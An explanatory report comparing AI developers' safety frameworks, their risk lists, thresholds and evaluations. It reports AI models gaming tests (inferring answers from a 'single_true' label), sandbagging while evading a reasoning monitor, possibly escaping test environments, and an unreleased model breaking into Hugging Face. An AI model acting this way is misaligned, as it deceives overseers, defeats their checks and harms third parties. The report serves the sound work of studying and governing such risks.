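# Which Risks AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Cover and Which They Leave Out

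## What safety frameworks are and which risks they list today

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI names the severe risks its models might create, describes how capable a model must become before each risk turns serious, and states which safeguards the company will then require. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Frontier", which appears in the titles of most such documents, means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

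METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, when METR updated its survey of these documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

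### From a named risk to a required safeguard

A typical framework has four parts: a risk category, a capability threshold, an evaluation and a required safeguard. OpenAI's category for biological and chemical weapons shows how the parts connect.

OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, with what help, and how. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI worries that a model could help people with only basic training make a known agent, and that terror attacks by non-state groups would become more likely and more frequent. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

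Two thresholds follow from the threat model. A model reaches "High" when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

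OpenAI tests a model on five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions cover laboratory troubleshooting, and others check whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and slower checks, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, can follow. OpenAI treats any single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence, not just test scores, to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

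If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. These can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, and limiting access to people the company has reason to trust. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. The committee reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At the Critical level, the requirements begin during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it specifies adequate safeguards.

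The Critical level was hypothetical when OpenAI wrote those rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time, in the cybersecurity category. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

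Google's procedure is similar, but it also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, so that a model cannot pass a dangerous level unnoticed between full assessments.

### Capability, harm, uplift and marginal risk

A capability is something a model can do. It harms people only if someone has the motive, money and equipment to misuse it, and defences fail. Skill at troubleshooting virus cultures, for example, is as useful to a vaccine laboratory as to a terrorist cell.

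Developers still base most of their thresholds on capabilities. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines them as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. Such thresholds are practical because a company can test a model's abilities before release, before anyone has been harmed. But the company then has to rely on a threat model to explain how those abilities would lead to harm, and if the threat model is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too.

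Some thresholds depend on more than a model's capabilities. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Whether a model meets that description depends partly on what its owners have allowed it to do. One of Google's levels for AI research depends on whether models have already helped to speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate.

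For weapons and cyberattacks, developers usually measure uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using a model. If one novice in ten can complete a laboratory step with ordinary internet access, and three in ten can do it with a model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Its size depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example in its threshold for novel weapons. All three baselines are fixed, so a model's measured uplift does not shrink when a rival releases an equally strong model.

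Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or other available models already make possible. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few protections, Google's assessors may conclude that another release adds little risk, and they may consider this when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI is stricter and may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

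Anthropic handles the same difficulty by splitting its commitments into two lists. One covers what it plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to this second list unilaterally. Its earlier policy had promised to bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level regardless of other companies. These clauses address a real problem, since one careful company cannot make the world safe by itself. But if several developers reason about marginal risk at once, each can find that its own model adds almost no risk while the total keeps rising.

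### The categories in force

The table below separates categories whose thresholds trigger safeguards from those that a developer marks as exploratory or still under research. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Framework and date | Categories whose thresholds trigger safeguards | Exploratory or research status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Thresholds include: known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Within automated research, Anthropic for now evaluates AI research only |
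| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; machine learning research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | METR records no such split |
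| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | METR records no such split |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | METR records no such split |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | METR records no such split |

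The last four rows show the frameworks as of METR's survey and may be out of date, as the versions it listed for Anthropic and Google were by the following April. OpenAI's entry is the oldest of the first three and may be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI has already changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low.

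A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model is sandbagging when it performs differently in a test than it would in real use, so that the test gives a misleading result. Autonomous replication means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.

The developers' status labels do not correspond exactly. OpenAI calls the categories in the third column Tracked Categories and those in the fourth Research Categories. For a Research Category, it promises to develop threat models, work on measuring the capability and share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical level. A Research Category can still create requirements. If OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine safeguards, and the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, the company must show that its protections work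 despite that tendency.

Google labels harmful manipulation as exploratory, but gives it a critical capability level (CCL), a recommended security level and the same process for deciding on safeguards as its other misuse risks. It also warns that research on the subject is at an early stage and that Google may change the threshold substantially.

In 2026, Google added a tier below its CCLs, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark the point at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches only a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than the safety case required at a CCL. Google has set TCLs for CBRN weapons and for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment TCL when it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining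 human control.

No entry in the third column is binding as a contract is. Anthropic sets out much of its planned work in a safety roadmap, and describes the goals there as public targets and "not hard commitments". xAI refers to thresholds that it "may utilize".

### What most frameworks share

METR's survey includes more companies than the table and covers procedure as well as risks. All twelve frameworks contain measures to limit misuse of deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven address the protection of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a deployment, eight give conditions for stopping development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The four-part scheme described above therefore fits most of these documents, but METR found no capability thresholds in the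 frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common risks in the frameworks. In its list, eleven of the twelve companies name biological weapons or a broader class that contains them, ten name cyber risks outright, and six name automated AI research. Only two, Google and NVIDIA, name persuasion or manipulation.

A few frameworks include risks short of catastrophe. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. METR attributes the difference from other frameworks to an emphasis on risks specific to a domain of use. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has only two risks on its initial list, biological threats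 and offensive cybersecurity. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, treats autonomous replication as a separate category, while Naver, the South Korean internet company, uses the broad categories of misuse and loss of control.

### How the lists have changed

OpenAI built the first version of its framework, a beta, around what it called Tracked Risk Categories. Most developers have since revised their lists, as the main changes at the three developers with dated versions show.

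| Date | Developer and version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Persuasion and model autonomy among the original categories |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, 2 | Dropped persuasion. Demoted nuclear and radiological to research status. Split model autonomy into AI self-improvement (tracked), long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (both research). Added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research |
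| 22 September 2025 | Google, 3.0 | Harmful manipulation and misalignment on the list by this version |
| 17 April 2026 | Google, 3.1 | Merged misalignment, until then exploratory, with machine learning research. Added a lower threshold for CBRN |
| Between 14 May 2025 and 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.4 | Reworded its CBRN thresholds to cover chemical and biological weapons. Added misaligned AI systems. Widened AI research to research in key domains |

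A developer can also change a risk category's threshold without renaming the category. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### What the developers claim for their lists

None of the three developers presents its list of risks as complete. Google's scope section limits the framework to severe risks and refers to other company practices for the rest. Anthropic writes that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do, and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many harms that do not meet the framework's criteria. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both address legal requirements in separate documents.

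OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain their short lists of risks differently. OpenAI says it believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and it uses written criteria to identify them. Anthropic says its list covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which leaves open that there are others. Google says early research suggests that severe or significant risks are most likely to arise in its four domains, and that it keeps looking for more.

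A company therefore doesn't necessarily ignore a risk that its list leaves out, but the omission still has a consequence, which is unusually clear in Google's framework. Under that framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels is considered to pose an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If the model is dangerous in some way outside the four domains, Google has to catch the danger through another process.

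## The tests a risk must pass to be listed

A framework's thresholds and safeguards apply only to the risks it lists, so how a company chooses those risks matters. OpenAI uses five written criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four similar features. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, then the abilities the model would need to do so.

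### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with binding thresholds, if the resulting risk passes all five tests: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these tests partly on Meta's framework. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that preparing for such capabilities in advance is a priority.

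A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. The definition sets no minimum probability, so an unlikely disaster can qualify. It excludes vague worries and may also exclude harms that build up from thousands of small causes, because those harms have no single pathway to trace.

A risk is measurable only if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. So whether a risk passes depends on the state of the science as well as on the danger. OpenAI made long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) a Research Category because the threat model was not yet mature. Better threat models and tests could move it onto the tracked list even if the danger had not grown.

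OpenAI says it set a high threshold for severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The definition does not specify whether the damage must come from one event or can add up over many. For example, a fraud scheme that takes $10,000 from each of a thousand people causes a loss of $10 million, and it would take ten thousand such schemes to reach even $100 billion. A company that judged each scheme separately would not find severe harm, however many schemes there were.

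OpenAI counts a harm as "net new" if the same kind of actor could not already cause it at the same scale and cost using tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. This makes the test less strict than its name suggests, because old kinds of harm can pass. For example, a nerve agent made by someone with only basic training could count as new, and so could a cheaper version of an old harm. Harms fail the test if the same people could already cause them about as easily. OpenAI gives no figure for how much cheaper a harm must become, which leaves many cases open to judgement.

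A risk meets the last criterion if people would feel the severe harm immediately, or if nobody would have a feasible way to put it right afterwards. A slow harm therefore passes only if nobody can feasibly reverse it. This is hard to judge in advance, because a society may have years to respond to a gradual change and still fail to do so.

OpenAI calls its assessment "holistic" and consults academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Applying the five tests takes a lot of judgement, and another company could reach different answers. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, for example, because it sees a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. It left autonomous replication off the tracked list because the threat model was immature.

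A capability that fails the five criteria can still become a Research Category, or OpenAI can deal with it elsewhere, as it does with persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. The criteria therefore determine only which capabilities become Tracked Categories, and OpenAI assesses some other risks because of the law.

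### The Frontier Model Forum's four features

The Frontier Model Forum describes its features as shared by the risks for which frameworks are especially valuable, not as strict conditions for listing a risk. The features overlap heavily with OpenAI's criteria, but one of OpenAI's criteria has no counterpart among them.

| Question | OpenAI's criterion | Frontier Model Forum's feature |
|---|---|---|
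| Is there a route to the harm? | Plausible: an identifiable causal pathway | Credibility: a credible pathway, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Can developers test for it? | Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | No separate feature |
| How large is the harm? | Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars |
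| What does AI add? | Net new: not achievable at that scale or cost, or by that actor, without frontier AI | Heightened marginal risk: more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools |
| How fast or lasting is it? | Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility: instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

The Forum's economic figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's, so a disaster that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would meet the Forum's description but not OpenAI's. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard definition. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

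The Forum's lack of a measurability test matters more. The Forum names three areas in which developers are approaching consensus: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. It includes the last area even though it calls the risks there "entirely novel" and says that they lack established methods of assessment. Under OpenAI's rules, a risk that developers cannot yet assess stays in the research tier, where OpenAI has put most of its autonomy risks.

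### Working from paths to capabilities

To identify risks, Google's staff consider what their models can do, how the models tend to behave and what tools they have, along with internal lists of risks and outside research. They then decide which risks could be significant or severe. For each domain they choose, they develop specific scenarios and set each critical capability level (CCL) at the smallest set of abilities that would be enough for severe harm.

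Google's method has no separate test for novelty or immediacy, but it considers both later. Its baseline is a world without generative AI, which works much like a novelty test. Google also considers how quickly harm occurs when it recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights. For harmful manipulation, it cites the slower pace of harm as a reason to avoid very costly security. A slow risk can therefore stay on Google's list with lighter protection, while OpenAI might leave it off.

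The idea of a smallest set has a weakness, because several quite different abilities might each be enough to cause the same harm, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A model might be able to help develop an engineered pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it is very good at learning any skill, or because it is very good at planning the work and delegating it. A developer who tests only for biological knowledge could miss the other routes. Google partly avoids the problem by defining its CBRN threshold by how much the model helps attackers, whichever of its skills provides that help, but Google's tests still have to cover those skills.

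Anthropic and Meta used similar reasoning in the early-2025 frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed. Meta described identifying the key capabilities that would let an attacker carry out a threat scenario. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case, for each threshold, that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. It also promised to show that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, a demanding standard because it applies to what Anthropic leaves out as well. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now describes its list as the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

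### Why nuclear weapons are not on OpenAI's tracked list

OpenAI's criteria can exclude even a risk that is widely considered large, such as nuclear weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories. It did not say whether they met each criterion, but it gave enough of its reasons to go through the criteria one by one.

Severity is the easiest test for nuclear weapons to pass, because one nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more people than the definition requires. The deaths would be immediate, so the risk also counts as instantaneous. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a less certain case. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and is giving nuclear risks priority in its research.

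Whether the risk is net new depends on who builds the weapon. Several states have had nuclear weapons for decades, but no terrorist group is known to have built one. If a model enabled a terrorist group to build one, the risk would be net new, because the group could not have done so with the tools of 2021.

Plausibility is more doubtful. Basic information about weapon design is public, but OpenAI notes that building a working weapon takes considerable expertise, much of it classified. The builder also needs specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. A model cannot supply that material, but its advice might be enough for a group that already had the material and lacked the expertise, so a narrow pathway exists.

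Nuclear risk most clearly fails the test of measurability. To test a model properly, OpenAI would need questions whose answers predict success in building a weapon, and experts who could grade the answers. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and the law restricts information and equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Without the secret knowledge, it is hard to show that a high test score means a model is dangerous, or that a low score means it is safe.

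OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about weapons, tests how well the models refuse such questions, and plans to consult US national security officials. If it found a dangerous capability, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government. But OpenAI has no High level for nuclear capability that would require it to hold back a release.

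Google keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN domain, alongside chemical and biological ones. A model reaches the domain's critical capability level (CCL) if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This one threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, so nuclear weapons can stay on the list without a threshold of their own. A model that reached the CCL through biology alone would trigger the same process.

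OpenAI similarly groups chemical weapons with biological weapons and uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category. If OpenAI had judged chemical weapons separately, they would have needed their own test. Google and OpenAI therefore differ on nuclear weapons partly because they group risks differently. Google's wider category does not show that Google can measure nuclear uplift better than OpenAI can.

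### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum defends short lists of risks by treating frameworks as an addition to ordinary risk management. Companies cover other harms with other policies, and they reserve frameworks for risks that those policies may not handle well. The Forum compares this with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organisations also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

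One advantage of a short list is that it can have clear triggers. A threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has reached it, which is the best argument for OpenAI's measurability test. If no test could show that a model had reached a threshold, the company might never act on it, and a list of such thresholds would seem to offer more protection than it did.

The safeguards are also burdensome. At the Critical level, OpenAI may have to stop developing a model. Constantin reported that one recent measure, a system that monitors a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text that the model processes), adds about 20 per cent to the computing OpenAI needs. That increase may be reasonable for monitoring a model that can break into well-protected systems, but few companies would accept it to prevent every kind of bad answer. Google DeepMind (2025) apparently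 considered this burden too. When it revised its framework in September 2025, it said it had sharpened its CCLs to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance.

The Forum adds that governments generally recognise the risks on these lists, and that international laws and norms already cover some of them. People in different cultures may disagree much more about other harms from AI. This argument is strong for chemical and biological weapons but weaker for autonomous AI systems, which, by the Forum's own account, have no comparable history. The risks left out could still be as large as those listed, because wide agreement shows only that a risk is familiar.

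The Forum's report is good evidence of how its members justify their choices, but it isn't an independent check on those choices, because the members are the companies that would have to pay for a longer list.

### The risks nobody has thought of

Collman and colleagues argue that the approach assumes developers already know which risks matter. They published their review through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation focused on the dangers of superhuman AI, but they speak only for themselves. They examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, including OpenAI's first version but not its current one.

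They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and allows for mines that no detector can find. They think most frameworks are meant to avoid known dangers and some developers do research that improves detection, but almost nothing in the frameworks deals with unknown dangers.

Their reasoning starts from how developers list risks. Experts imagine disasters, choose warning signs and write thresholds around them. Experts will not be able to describe every risk, and the ones they describe may not be typical. AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. Safeguards built for the listed danger may do nothing about the unlisted one.

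Google's rule that a model below every listed level is an acceptable risk depends on the kind of inference they criticise. Google reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm, which follows only if the levels cover every important path to such harm. Google also looks for general jumps in ability between versions of a model, but when it finds one, it assesses the model more closely against the levels already on the list.

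Collman and colleagues use Anthropic's treatment of persuasion as an example. In its March 2025 policy, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said it did not understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Yet in the same policy it promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that ignorance can't support that claim. A developer could instead justify leaving persuasion out by arguing that the chance of catastrophe was below some stated figure.

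They want developers to estimate the total risk from their work, with an allowance for unknown dangers, to state how much risk they will accept, and to stop if the estimate is higher than that. They acknowledge that these numbers would be guesses, but think publishing them would let outsiders challenge the reasoning behind them. They also believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, and expect honest estimates to show that current development is reckless. Their point about incomplete lists does not depend on that forecast.

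The Frontier Model Forum's report deals with the same difficulty, though it is not a reply to the review. Some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in fields outside the current list. They can then use the four features to decide whether to add what they find. OpenAI made a similar promise in its first framework to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Collman and colleagues welcomed the promise but thought it insufficient, because a search protects people only after it has found something. Studying released models has the further drawback that people may be harmed before developers discover the risk.

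The Forum has a better answer on numerical estimates. Nuclear engineers can often estimate probabilities from records of how often components have failed, but AI developers have no such records for the disasters they fear, so their figures usually come from expert opinion. A figure for unknown risks could affect how fast a developer went ahead, which is the decision Collman and colleagues most want to change, though it would not help the developer decide what to test or which safeguard to build.

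An incident in July 2026 gives their argument some support, though not quite for the reason they emphasise. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, so adding more risks to the list would not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI might have prevented it by monitoring the model as a precaution, without first concluding that it was dangerous.

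## Weapons and cyberattacks, the risks most frameworks share

Almost every safety framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. To define these risks, a developer has to decide who would use the model, how much it would help them and how much damage they could do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made different decisions on these points, even where their categories have nearly the same name.

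### How the thresholds compare

| Threshold | Who gains the ability | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | People with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or the model itself when connected to laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production process without human involvement |
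| Google, CBRN, tracked level (TCL) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, CBRN, critical level (CCL) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a known type of weapon and using it |
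| Anthropic, CB-2 | A project that would otherwise need world-leading specialists | A working substitute for those specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Automation that removes existing limits on the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model itself, given tools or a broad goal | Unaided attacks on many well-protected critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish |
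| Google, cyber, critical level (CCL) | No particular actor | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 level (for "chemical and biological") both concern people with modest training who want to make a weapon that already exists. Many more people have a science degree than have worked in a weapons programme, so a model that helped those with a degree could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. According to *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of Anthropic's policy, the company judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

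OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 level mainly concern new weapons, which could be worse than any that exist. Anthropic has changed its criteria for this risk several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, according to its policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). CB-2 later referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded it again to require that a model be able to replace the world's leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policy changes. But the new threshold may be harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace those specialists.

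Google uses expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model could therefore reach Google's critical level by making a known kind of attack more likely or by making an attack worse. No test can observe expected harm directly, so Google's assessors have to infer it from what the model does in their reference scenarios.

OpenAI asks whether the help a model gives is "meaningful", Anthropic whether it is significant, and Google whether it is enough to add severe expected harm. None of the three gives a number for this uplift, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model had passed the threshold.

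The stated size of the harm also affects these thresholds less than one might expect. OpenAI's separate framework for meeting legal requirements sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet its top two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks describe almost the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

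Cyber thresholds differ from weapons thresholds because the attacker may be the model itself. A model that is good at breaking into systems might break out of OpenAI's test environments or disable the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. At the High level, OpenAI therefore requires protections against misaligned behaviour before wide internal use and protections against malicious customers before release.

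Developers also expect defenders to adapt to cyberattacks more easily than to some weapons. Google says that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation make very costly protection of model weights unnecessary at its cyber level, but that defences against certain CBRN threats are difficult to build. It still recommends the same level of security for both, because the groups that would gain most from help with CBRN weapons have fewer resources and probably couldn't steal a model.

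Everyday cybercrime and fraud mostly fall below these thresholds. OpenAI has in mind disasters such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

### Which of these risks are easy to test

OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure. It and other companies may concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks because they know how to test for them, while other risks may be just as bad. This criticism combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: these risks are easier to test for, they receive more evaluation effort, and they receive more effort than their share of expected harm warrants.

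Cyber skills are relatively easy to test, because an attack on a practice system either works or fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested and protected the model, describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 such challenges. In each, the model receives a known software flaw and must use it to run its own code on a target and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A second check confirms that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

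Even so, cyber tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100 per cent on another benchmark, ExploitBench, at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. It may have remembered some of the flaws, which were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also retired the two tests it had used to identify High cyber capability, because recent models do too well on them for the scores to be informative.

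The ability to help make biological weapons is much harder to test for. A company can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and count how many succeed, so OpenAI tests the model for skills that it thinks an attacker would need. It believes one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory knowledge, especially knowing what to do when a procedure fails. Its four tests for the High level therefore consist of questions about laboratory work, and OpenAI compares the model's answers with those of experts.

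| Skill tested | Expert-based threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI cautiously counts refusals as correct answers, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passes three of the four thresholds when refusals count as correct, but only two when they do not. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy, and it is considering retiring them. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High based on this evidence.

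The tests for the Critical level measure the danger even less directly. OpenAI uses harmless tasks as stand-ins, such as predicting how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. It says that setting a threshold for most of these tests is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, below the provisional threshold of 0.60, and also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests.

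OpenAI is retiring two of its earlier tests of biological design because it found faults in them. One asked the model which of five candidate proteins worked, without saying how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one worked from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". The other test graded the model's designs against the predictions of a different AI system, so a higher score might mean only that the model had learned to copy that system's mistakes.

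A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so these results do not show that it hides its abilities by choice, but they do make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

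Anthropic has had similar trouble. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged growing uncertainty about measuring capability thresholds, particularly in biology, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

The claim that these risks are easier to test is therefore true of cyberattacks. For biological weapons, companies can easily measure what a model knows but have much more trouble measuring whether that knowledge would help someone cause harm.

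### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

A randomised trial can measure uplift more directly. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial that compared 153 novices doing laboratory work with or without help from AI models. Among those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around this estimate was wide.

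The completion rates are weak evidence that the models did not help, because very few people finished. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished with AI help and five without it. The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven.

That is enough to rule out a dramatic effect among these participants. If the models had enabled a third or a half of the novices to finish, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. The trial can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The estimate for single tasks suggests some benefit but is too imprecise to show how much.

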